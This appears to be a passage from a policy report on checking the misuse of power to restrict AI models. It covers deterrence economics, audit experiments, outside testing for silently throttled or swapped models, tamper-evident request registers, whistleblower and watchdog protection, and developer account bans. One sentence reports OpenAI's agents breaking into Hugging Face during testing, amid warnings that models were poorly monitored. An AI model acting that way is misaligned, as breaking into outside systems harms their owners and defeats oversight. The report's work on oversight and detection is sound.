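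More publicity would not deter the shutdown, because everyone has already noticed it. Even if proof always led to a penalty, the expected penalty would rise only to 9, which is still less than the benefit. But if reviewers could prove their case 30% of the time instead of 10%, the expected penalty would be 13.5, which is more than the benefit.

Deterring the delay requires outsiders to notice it more often. Making any one of the other links certain would raise the expected cost to 1.25 at most, while raising the chance of notice to 50% would bring it to 5, well above the benefit of 2. Adding ten percentage points triples a 5% chance but raises a 50% chance by only a fifth, so strengthening the weakest link is usually worthwhile unless it is very expensive.

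If reformers could strengthen only one link, they should make quiet restrictions easier to notice. Otherwise, an official who finds that shutdowns have become risky can switch to quiet delays, which would still be worth the risk. The June order to Anthropic resembles the shutdown in the table because everybody noticed it and Howard Lutnick signed it, but people still dispute whether it was justified.

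Raising the chance that misuse is proven does little good unless reviewers can tell justified orders from unjustified ones. If reviewers condemned both equally often, they would deter honest officials more easily than vindictive ones, because an honest official gains nothing personally from an order. Test results and written reasons from the day of the order help because they can show whether it was justified.

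### What happened when governments raised the odds

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of detection in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken had engineers dig samples from each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The engineers also checked local prices and wages, and built short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft. Olken counted the difference between a village's reported spending and the engineers' estimate of the road's actual cost as missing money.

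About 28% of the spending on the roads was missing in villages without the audit threat, compared with 19% in villages with it. Olken estimated the reduction at about eight percentage points across several versions of the analysis. That is a substantial fall, but officials were still stealing even though the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold.

The later links explain much of this. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. Olken's estimates suggest that audits cut the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years, probably because voters could punish theft, which prosecutors seldom did.

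Some officials also seem to have switched to another form of corruption. The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on an audited road than on an unaudited one. For comparison, 30% of all households had someone working on the road. The relatives may have been better workers, but Olken found some evidence that the jobs were favours. Officials who replaced formal orders restricting AI with telephone calls would be making a similar switch.

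Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor officials. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at public meetings about spending by about 40%, but had little effect on the total amount stolen. Theft of wages fell, apparently because workers came to defend their own pay, but theft of materials did not. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, which prevented village leaders from directing the forms to their supporters. AI users may likewise complain about losing their own access but ignore a restriction that harms the wider public. They should be able to complain to someone other than the developer or the department that imposed the restriction.

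Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that these invitations and forms did substantially reduce theft in villages without an audit but had no effect in audited villages. Official auditors may lead other people to stop looking, so an AI oversight body should publish enough for journalists and users to keep checking its work.

Brazil's audit lottery, which Ferraz and Finan had used to study voters, also let researchers test whether an audit changes later behaviour. By February 2015 auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose both groups, any difference between them is most likely due to the earlier audits.

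Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. It also fell by 7.5% when a neighbouring municipality had been audited, but only in places with local media, where mayors were likely to hear about that audit. Mayors apparently changed their behaviour because they thought an audit had become more likely. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%, and Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. The 72% figure depends on their economic model, so it is less certain than the comparison between municipalities.

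The same paper describes a Puerto Rican programme in which mayors could anticipate the audits. Corruption fell when auditors published their reports just before an election, but the improvement faded in later rounds. A small AI oversight body could therefore check a random sample of requests each month, so that no official could be sure of escaping review.

These experiments support the basic model, but they don't provide the missing numbers for AI. Engineers can weigh the gravel in a road, and everyone agrees that stealing it is wrong, but there is no similar way to measure whether an AI model was too dangerous to leave online.

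### Officials whom detection does not deter

If an official expects no penalty, F is zero and a higher chance of detection does not deter them. A minister who acts on a president's wishes, for example, may expect praise. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior bureaucrats in Brazil stayed in office even after audits had uncovered strong evidence of corruption. The remedy is to give the power to penalize an official to somebody outside that official's chain of command, such as a legislature that controls the department's budget.

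Other officials sincerely believe they are right, but can still do great damage. They expect any honest reviewer to agree with them, so they see little risk in being detected, and a harsher penalty will not deter them. A second opinion before the order is renewed might help, because it tests their belief.

Penalties also deter much less when they are distant. If an official cares half as much about a penalty for each year it is delayed, a penalty of 100 that arrives in four years weighs about 6 today. Canada's courts took almost that long to finish reviewing its 2022 emergency, and by then a minister may have left politics. Orders that expire after a week unless renewed work better on impatient officials, because they could lose the benefit of the order almost immediately.

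A fine on a company may fall on its shareholders while the manager who misused a restriction keeps a bonus, so p × F can be high for the company but close to zero for the manager.

### Which restrictions people can see

Restrictions milder than a shutdown differ in how much of them outsiders can see.

| Restriction | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slower answers or a lower cap on requests | Whether an official asked for it or the company was short of computing power |
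| Selective access | Some applicants learn of a refusal | The full list of approved users and the reasons for it |
| Reduced capability | Often nothing, unless the company gives notice | Which subjects or customers get weaker answers |
| Delayed release | Nothing, if the model is unannounced | That a finished model exists and somebody is holding it back |

Reduced capability is especially hard to notice because a user who gets a poor answer will probably blame the model or the question. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a limit that deliberately weakened its help, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods Anthropic listed, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic,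 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The covert limit on Claude Fable 5 became public because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page safety document and readers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to a changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests affected by the limit now trigger a switch to an older Opus model. Without that paragraph in the safety document, the affected researchers might have needed weeks to notice a pattern.

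OpenAI made its restrictions on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex only partly visible to users. If a request looked like hacking, automated monitors sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Technical logs showed which model had answered, but some of OpenAI's products did not yet notify users of the switch. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (February 2026), a user described finding the switch in the logs after the tool suddenly felt different. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but it shows how an ordinary customer can use logs to confirm a suspected switch.

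Outsiders can't examine a model whose release has been delayed, whereas they can compare a public model's answers from one week to the next. The public learned about the GPT-5.6 preview because people talked and OpenAI announced it. If everyone had stayed silent, the delay would have looked like an ordinary development schedule. Where employees or companies fear retaliation for speaking, this kind of restriction could remain secret indefinitely.

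### Testing a hosted model from outside

Researchers who study internet shutdowns have faced a similar problem for more than a decade. Georgia Tech's Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project checks whether a country's networks still announce routes to the rest of the internet and reply to automated probes. A sudden drop in several signals at once reveals a shutdown even if the government denies it.

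Detecting a block on a single website requires measurement from inside the country. Volunteers for the Open Observatory of Network Interference run an app that tries to open a list of sites and compares the results with those from an unrestricted connection. The project publishes the data so that anyone can check them.

Researchers can even detect throttling. When Russia slowed Twitter in March 2021, Diwen Xue and colleagues recorded an ordinary connection to Twitter and replayed it through Russian networks, first unchanged and then with its contents scrambled so that the filtering equipment could not recognise it. The unchanged traffic ran at about 130 to 150 kilobits per second while the scrambled traffic ran at normal speed, which ruled out congestion as the cause (*Throttling Twitter*, 2021).

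AI testers could borrow this design. Volunteers in different countries and companies would send the same questions to a hosted model on a fixed schedule and record how quickly it responds, how often it refuses and how good its answers are. If one group's results worsened while everyone else's stayed the same, a general fault would be an unlikely cause. The testers would need many repetitions, because a language model's answers can vary even when nobody has changed the model.

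Existing tests mostly look for companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that no single response can reveal the swap if the company makes it only some of the time, so its test examines a batch of responses. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model.

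*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many questions a tester needs:

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that the company diverts, q is the chance that the tester can recognize a diverted answer as diverted, and δ is the chance the tester will accept of missing the diversion. The formula follows from the chance that none of m questions reveals the diversion, which is roughly e^(−εqm).

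If a company diverts 10% of requests and a tester can recognize a tenth of the diverted answers, the tester needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of detecting the practice. Fable's hidden limit affected only about 0.03% of traffic. Assuming a tenth of those answers were also recognizable, a tester sending a random mix of ordinary questions would need about 100,000. A tester who asked only about building frontier models, and triggered the limit every time, would need about 30. These are minimum figures, because a model that isn't diverting requests sometimes gives odd answers too, and the tester must rule out false alarms.

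Tests should therefore cover sensitive subjects separately. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers counted the model's refusals as failures. The model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. Its overall score fell much less, so a tester who looked only at that score would have badly underestimated the effect on scientists.

Outsiders have no clean copy of a closed model such as Fable to compare with the version they are served. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this problem by testing companies that host open-weight models, since testers can run the original themselves. It also warns that a dishonest company could recognise special test questions and send only those to the real model. Testers can make this harder by using questions that look like ordinary work and sending them from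 ordinary accounts. For closed models, they can save answers from launch day as a baseline, though later answers may differ because the company improved or retrained the model for innocent reasons.

Even a perfect test can show only that a service has changed, not who changed it or why. When Egypt's networks vanished from the internet in January 2011, measurements showed the outage within minutes, but outsiders learned who was behind it because Vodafone announced that the authorities had told mobile operators to suspend service. A slower or weaker AI model may reflect a government request, a company's own policy or a software bug, and a reviewer needs internal records to tell these apart.

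### Records that are hard to falsify

A developer could keep a log of every change to its access lists, usage caps, filters and model versions, with the time and the person who approved it. The log need not include users' conversations. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day, it cannot secretly change earlier entries.

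The fingerprints prove that nobody altered an entry, but a developer can still write a false entry or leave one out. The government and the developer should therefore each keep a separate record of official requests. A reviewer can compare the two and investigate any request that appears in only one. The official and the developer would then both have to break the rules to hide a request, and any employee who knew could expose them.

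Each register entry should name the official and the model involved, and give the request, its reason and its expiry date. Requests made by phone or in meetings have to be recorded too. The oversight body could publish the number of requests every month, including months with none. Google has published counts of government requests to remove online content since 2010, so companies can disclose this kind of pressure without revealing every case.

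A register also makes misuse easier to prove if failing to record a request is itself an offence. Reviewers can show that a call took place and went unrecorded much more easily than they can prove that an official had a grudge. A modest but certain penalty for failing to record a request could deter more unrecorded requests than a severe penalty for bad motives that nobody can prove.

Users need notices as well as access to logs, since most people will never open a log. Anthropic now intends Fable's safety checks to switch users visibly to an Opus model, though it blocks some requests without switching to another model. Besides showing that another model has answered, a notice should include whether the company acted on its own policy or at an official's request, and a reference number that matches the register. The user could give that number to a journalist, a lawyer or a member of Congress,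 who could ask for the reasons behind the restriction. If an immediate notice would alert an attacker, the oversight body could approve a short delay.

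## Intimidation of watchdogs and how to protect them

Registers and logs expose misuse only if people who notice something wrong are willing to report it. Suppose an official telephones a developer, asks it to delay a model quietly, and leaves the call out of the register. An engineer at the company who knows about the call will probably say nothing if she expects to lose her job for telling the oversight body. Reviewers will then see a register with no apparent gaps, just as they would if the official had been honest.

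A fall in complaints can mean that officials are behaving better or that they are intimidating people more effectively. Other checks, such as courts and the press, have the same weakness because they depend on people who are willing to sue or talk to reporters.

### How an investigation can expose the person who asked for it

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. An authority wants to stop misconduct that it cannot see, a witness sees it, and the wrongdoer can punish the witness. Applied to the engineer, a simple version runs as follows:

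1. The oversight body decides how often it will investigate after a report, and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The official misuses the power and warns the engineer that she will suffer if an investigation follows.
3. The engineer decides whether to send a private report.
4. The oversight body investigates at the rates it has chosen.
5. The official never sees the report but does see whether an investigation opens. If one does, the official punishes the engineer.

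Suppose a guilty official loses 10 units from an investigation and another 8 from punishing the engineer, because punishing her takes effort and may be discovered. The threat of punishment is severe enough to keep her quiet. The table uses these invented numbers to show the official's expected loss under four policies.

| Chance of investigation after a report / without one | Cost if the official makes no threat and she reports | Cost if the official threatens her and she stays silent | Cheaper choice |
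|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 10 | 0 | Threaten |
| 60% / 20% | 6 | 3.6 | Threaten |
| 60% / 40% | 6 | 7.2 | Make no threat |
| 100% / 60% | 10 | 10.8 | Make no threat |

If an oversight body investigates every report and nothing else, an official can escape investigation entirely by threatening the engineer who might report. Any investigation would prove that she had talked, so she stays silent, no investigation opens, and the official never has to carry out the threat.

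If the body also investigates 60% of unreported cases, the official will usually be investigated even if the engineer stays silent, and will then have to spend 8 on punishing her although she obeyed. The threat costs the official more than it saves, so the engineer can report.

The model assumes that the official can commit to the threat and would punish her even without knowing whether she talked, perhaps because nobody would believe the next threat if this one proved empty. Officials who can't commit so firmly would be less frightening.

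In general, a threat does not pay when

rate after a report ÷ rate without one < 1 + K ÷ D

Here K is the official's loss from retaliation and D is the damage an investigation does. With the numbers above, the limit is 1.8. The 60%/20% policy fails because its ratio is 3, so a little unpredictability is not always enough.

The formula also shows why unpredictability must be backed by law. If the official loses nothing by retaliating, no policy that responds to reports can protect the engineer. If a law against retaliation raised K from 8 to 25, the limit would rise to 3.5, and the 60%/20% policy would work.

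Extra investigations are expensive when misconduct is rare. If five officials in 100 misuse their power, the 60%/40% policy leads to 41 investigations and catches three of the five. Investigating 41 officials at random would catch about two, so most of the benefit comes from the random checks. AI is an unusually easy case because there are few frontier developers. The government's list of records about its testing framework includes only 28 messages to companies about early access, and a small office could check 60% of them in a few weeks. It could start each check with the same routine request for call logs, so that the official learns nothing from receiving one.

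A body that follows the 100%/60% policy also never has to ignore a report. Ignoring one would be hard to defend while a restriction was still hurting people. The body protects the engineer only through the checks it makes without a report.

The ratio also helps to interpret silence. If the body doubles both rates, the official stands to lose twice as much with or without a threat, so the incentive to threaten stays the same. If complaints then fall, better behaviour is a more likely explanation than greater fear.

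A related idea, letting people deny that they complained, has led factory workers to report more harassment. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues telephoned workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer and asked whether their managers had harassed them. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as complaints, so no manager could tell who had really complained. Only 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment when asked directly, and the rate was nearly four times as high with this method. The study did not test whether managers then behaved better.

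Another way to protect witnesses is to act only when several of them complain. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found that this can fail when the penalty is very large. If two complaints would ruin an offender, the offender has a reason to mistreat only one person. That victim expects to be the only one complaining and hesitates, while others may complain mainly because they expect someone else to. The complaints then reveal little about what happened, so an official who bullied one AI company and left its competitors alone could be quite safe. Pei and Strulovici's remedies include a smaller penalty, which is another reason to prefer modest but likely sanctions for officials who misuse a shutdown power.

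### Dismissing the government's own auditors

Inspectors general audit US federal departments from the inside. On the night of 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could have sent Congress the required notice and lawfully dismissed them all again a month later.

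Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it meant the president faced no practical penalty for ignoring the notice rule. The rule would still be worth enforcing, because an inspector with 30 days left in the job could preserve the files on a restriction as short as the one on Fable, and perhaps finish a first report.

The dismissals do not prove that Trump wanted to stop any particular investigation. In 1981, Ronald Reagan also removed the inspectors general he had inherited, then rehired several. But the successors to those Trump dismissed know that they can lose their jobs overnight and that a court may not reinstate them. This could deter them from writing some reports, though nobody can count how many.

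In February 2026, four months before the June order, fifteen members of Congress asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to find out whether the president's business interests had influenced approvals for selling AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). They also asked whether career staff or political appointees had made the licensing decisions. These are good questions for an inspector general, but an acting one can lose the post as soon as the president chooses somebody else. The 2022 law offers some protection by limiting most acting appointments to people who already work in an inspector general's office.

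Governments can also put pressure on watchdogs by withholding their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds that Congress had approved for the council that supports inspectors general. Several inspectors' websites went offline, including pages where people could report wrongdoing. The office released some of the money the next month, after Republican senators objected.

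Congress can protect a watchdog's budget by approving several years of funding at once, but that does not help if the White House refuses to release the money. The White House budget office does not control the Government Accountability Office's spending, but Congress does. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting the agency's budget by about half, but the cut did not become law.

### What remains of removal only for cause

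For 90 years Congress could make some agencies more independent by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for cause, usually neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court largely ended this on 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Fable. It held, by six votes to three, that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It also overruled the 1935 precedent that dozens of agencies had relied on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

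The ruling weakens Rasser's proposal for an AI security agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. The Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, which an agency would exercise when it ordered companies to restrict their models. A president could therefore probably dismiss its leaders at will. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from dismissal because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

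A body that only reads files and publishes reports has a better argument for protection from presidential dismissal, because it enforces nothing. But the Court did not fully define executive power, and it left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head. Congress should assume that any reviewer inside the executive branch could be dismissed without warning, which strengthens the case for giving the Accountability Office copies of the evidence.

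Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree. If a five-member agency could have at most three members from the president's party and needed four votes to renew a shutdown order, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree. If the president dismissed the two members from outside the party and left their seats empty, the agency could not renew the order.

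The same rule would be harmful in a body whose job is to help people. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears complaints from federal employees who believe their managers punished them for whistleblowing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had already let Trump dismiss members of this board in an emergency ruling. For about six months of 2025, the board then had too few members to decide appeals. A voting threshold is a good safeguard for decisions that should require wide agreement, such as extending a restriction, but it makes whistleblowers wait for help when a board has too few members.

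### Pressure on reporters

Much of the reporting about the June order relied on anonymous sources. Such sources have had more reason to worry since April 2025, when the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations.

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a contractor suspected of keeping classified documents, and the government told her she was not the target. But the search also put all her other sources at risk. Natanson had written a few weeks earlier that more than 1,000 federal employees had contacted her.

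Leaking classified information can be a crime, and some leaks endanger people, so the government has a legitimate interest in finding the source. In February a magistrate judge took a sensible middle course by having the court, rather than prosecutors, search the devices. But a source deciding whether to call a reporter cannot count on that, because the next judge may be less careful and would rule only after the government already had the phone.

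The Washington Post's story about the South Korean company with access to Mythos depended on people willing to talk. An official whose phone might be targeted next could reasonably have refused.

### OpenAI and its outside critics

Companies can intimidate watchdogs too. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the group's general counsel. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

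OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that the company wanted to know who was behind its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Asking about Encode's funding was fair, since a competitor could use a small nonprofit as a front. But OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk.

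Even a subpoena with a proper purpose is a far heavier burden on a group with three employees than on OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who runs another recipient, the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover his organisation afterwards. His group still alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group's persistence suggests that the pressure did not work on everyone, but if other groups quietly dropped their criticism, the press would not have reported it.

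### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's own staff know far more than outside critics. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by the employees' account, executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

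OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate the break-in and also gave information to Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, concerned that the company might have limited the audit.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out, but gave few details.

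The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The researchers were also reportedly in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with him. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs. They deny sharing any confidential information with outsiders.

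OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal also reports that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A stolen model design could be worth billions, and a company can't let each employee decide what to share. Disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence. But people also use them for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI has published no evidence of a leak. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which side is right.

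The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outside safety experts, and they don't know exactly what was forbidden. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to speak, without revealing any secrets, by publishing what they may tell an evaluator and letting an independent lawyer decide disputed cases before anyone loses a job.

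### When the watchdog is a developer

A developer is often the only outsider who knows that an official has asked it to hold back a model, which makes it a valuable watchdog over the government but also easy to threaten. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Judge Lin's ruling in the Pentagon case shows that this worry has a basis in real events.

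OpenAI accepted an informal request twelve days after Anthropic refused one and lost both models. Fear is a natural explanation, given Jeffrey Kessler's later remark to Congress about the export bureau's "tools", but OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It was already working with officials on the release, a two-week delay would do it little harm, and government testing might have found a real flaw. OpenAI also announced publicly that the government had asked for the delay, which a thoroughly frightened company probably would not have done.

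Other technology companies have given in to government pressure and explained why later or not at all. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after she demanded it. Apple cited safety information from law enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg waited until August 2024 to write to Congress that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not being more outspoken. Neither case proves that the company acted out of fear, but Zuckerberg's three-year delay suggests that companies don't reliably report pressure while the official concerned is still in office.

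The courts offer only partial help. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A developer could use this ruling if officials restricted its model because of the company's opinions. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a case by social media users because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Someone who lost access to a model after an official informally asked its developer to restrict it would face the same difficulty.

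A legal duty to register every request from an official would help developers more than a right to complain. When reporting is optional, an official can punish a company for doing it. If the law requires both sides to record each request, the company can truthfully say it had no choice. Its competitors would have to do the same, so no company would stand out as a troublemaker.

### Protecting people who report

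Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that many dangers from AI aren't illegal. They describe Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

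California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break its rules, according to Governor Newsom's office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

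SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

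The protection has large gaps, however:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor, or a salesperson who overhears something, falls outside it.
- It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers even if their account is correct.
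- It covers catastrophic dangers from the developer's activities and violations of SB 53 itself. An employee who reveals that an official improperly asked for a quiet delay is reporting neither.

California law also protects employees who report other illegal acts to the authorities, but an informal request may not be illegal. A statute that creates a shutdown power should therefore protect anyone who reports its misuse, including contractors and government staff, and let them report it to an approved outside evaluator.

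Anonymous channels work best when many people could have sent the message. If only five employees knew about a telephone call, an official or manager can guess who reported it, and the company can search its chat logs. To protect the source, the oversight body can delay its questions or include them in a routine check, as in the 100%/60% policy. It could also offer an "information escrow", as the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called it in 2012. An employee deposits a sealed, dated report, which the body opens only if somebody else deposits one about the same person. No employee has to come forward alone, but a second report may arrive long after the restriction has ended, or never.

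Paying whistleblowers can offset some of the risk they take. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. Rewarding people who expose a wrongful shutdown would be harder, since there is usually no stolen money to recover and share. It would be simpler for the oversight body to pay a fixed award, and only after confirming the report.

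### Several watchdogs with different bosses

If an official has a 50% chance of silencing each of three watchdogs, and those chances are independent, the chance of silencing all three is 12.5%. But having several watchdogs adds no protection against someone who can dismiss them all at once. The roughly 17 inspectors general worked in different departments, yet one president dismissed them in one night.

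A better arrangement would divide the work among people whom no single politician can fire. For example, a state official could examine the companies while congressional auditors watch the government. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety claims and the risks of its models. A president cannot fire him for it, because the state's voters elect him. He also doesn't depend on OpenAI for information the way an invited evaluator does, because he can use the courts to demand documents.

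Having several watchdogs costs more than having one, and each may assume that another is checking. A company may also have to answer the same questions from each of them. The watchdogs can avoid most of this duplicated work by sharing technical tests, while still reaching their own conclusions. They should not all depend on the same source of funding or on the same person to approve their access to secret files.

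### Keeping protected watchdogs honest

A watchdog that nobody can dismiss may become lazy, partisan or obsessed with one target. The United States learned this from its independent counsels, prosecutors whom a panel of judges appointed under a 1978 law to investigate senior officials. They had no fixed budget or deadline. Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Bill Clinton started with a land deal and expanded to cover an affair. By 1999 both parties had turned against the system, and they let the law expire.

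The trouble came largely from giving one person a single target, unlimited time and the power to prosecute. A reviewer of AI restrictions needs none of these. It could have a mandate covering every administration and developer, a fixed budget, and no power to punish. Its leader could serve one long, non-renewable term, so pleasing the current president would bring no reward. Anyone it criticises should be able to publish a reply alongside its report.

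Somebody must also be able to remove a bad reviewer. Congress could remove a reviewer who answers to it by a two-thirds vote of both chambers after a public hearing, and such a vote would pass only for serious misconduct. Inspectors general already review one another's work, and outside auditors could do the same for an AI reviewer by checking a sample of closed cases to see whether the reviewer had treated similar companies alike.

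Protected whistleblowers can also abuse their position. A competitor might send false reports about a developer, or an employee facing dismissal for poor work might raise a safety concern to keep their job. Legal protection should cover mistaken reports made on reasonable grounds, but not deliberate lies. Frequent checks that aren't prompted by a report protect the accused too, because people have little reason to treat an investigation as a sign of wrongdoing when it might be routine.

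## When the developer is the one who cuts off access

Developers restrict access to their models far more often than governments do. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts under its own rules in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of the checks on officials do not apply to these decisions. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a customer has no claim under it against a private developer. A federal appeals court rejected such a claim against YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get records from a company either. Customers have to rely on their contract, the developer's appeal process, consumer and competition law, or the press.

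### Five restrictions and how to contest them

| Restriction | Example | Who can object | Best available route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Anthropic closed 11.4 million in January–June 2026 | The account holder | Internal appeal |
| Excluding countries or owners | Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 | The excluded company | Publicity, or help from its government |
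| Cutting off a business customer | Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 | The customer | Contract claim, with an urgent request to a court |
| Withholding a model from the public | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 | Anyone left off the list | A request to join, or a complaint to a competition authority |
| Sending requests to a weaker model | OpenAI diverted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2 in February 2026 | Any user who notices | Publicity, then consumer law |

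Anthropic's ownership rule shuts out companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China. Anthropic argued that such owners might have to share data with intelligence services, or might use a subsidiary's access to copy Anthropic's models. The rule is crude, because it also excludes a Singapore subsidiary that has never dealt with a Chinese official. But that subsidiary has almost no legal argument against it. American companies may generally choose their customers, and discrimination laws, which protect people on grounds such as race, don't help a company excluded because of its shareholders.

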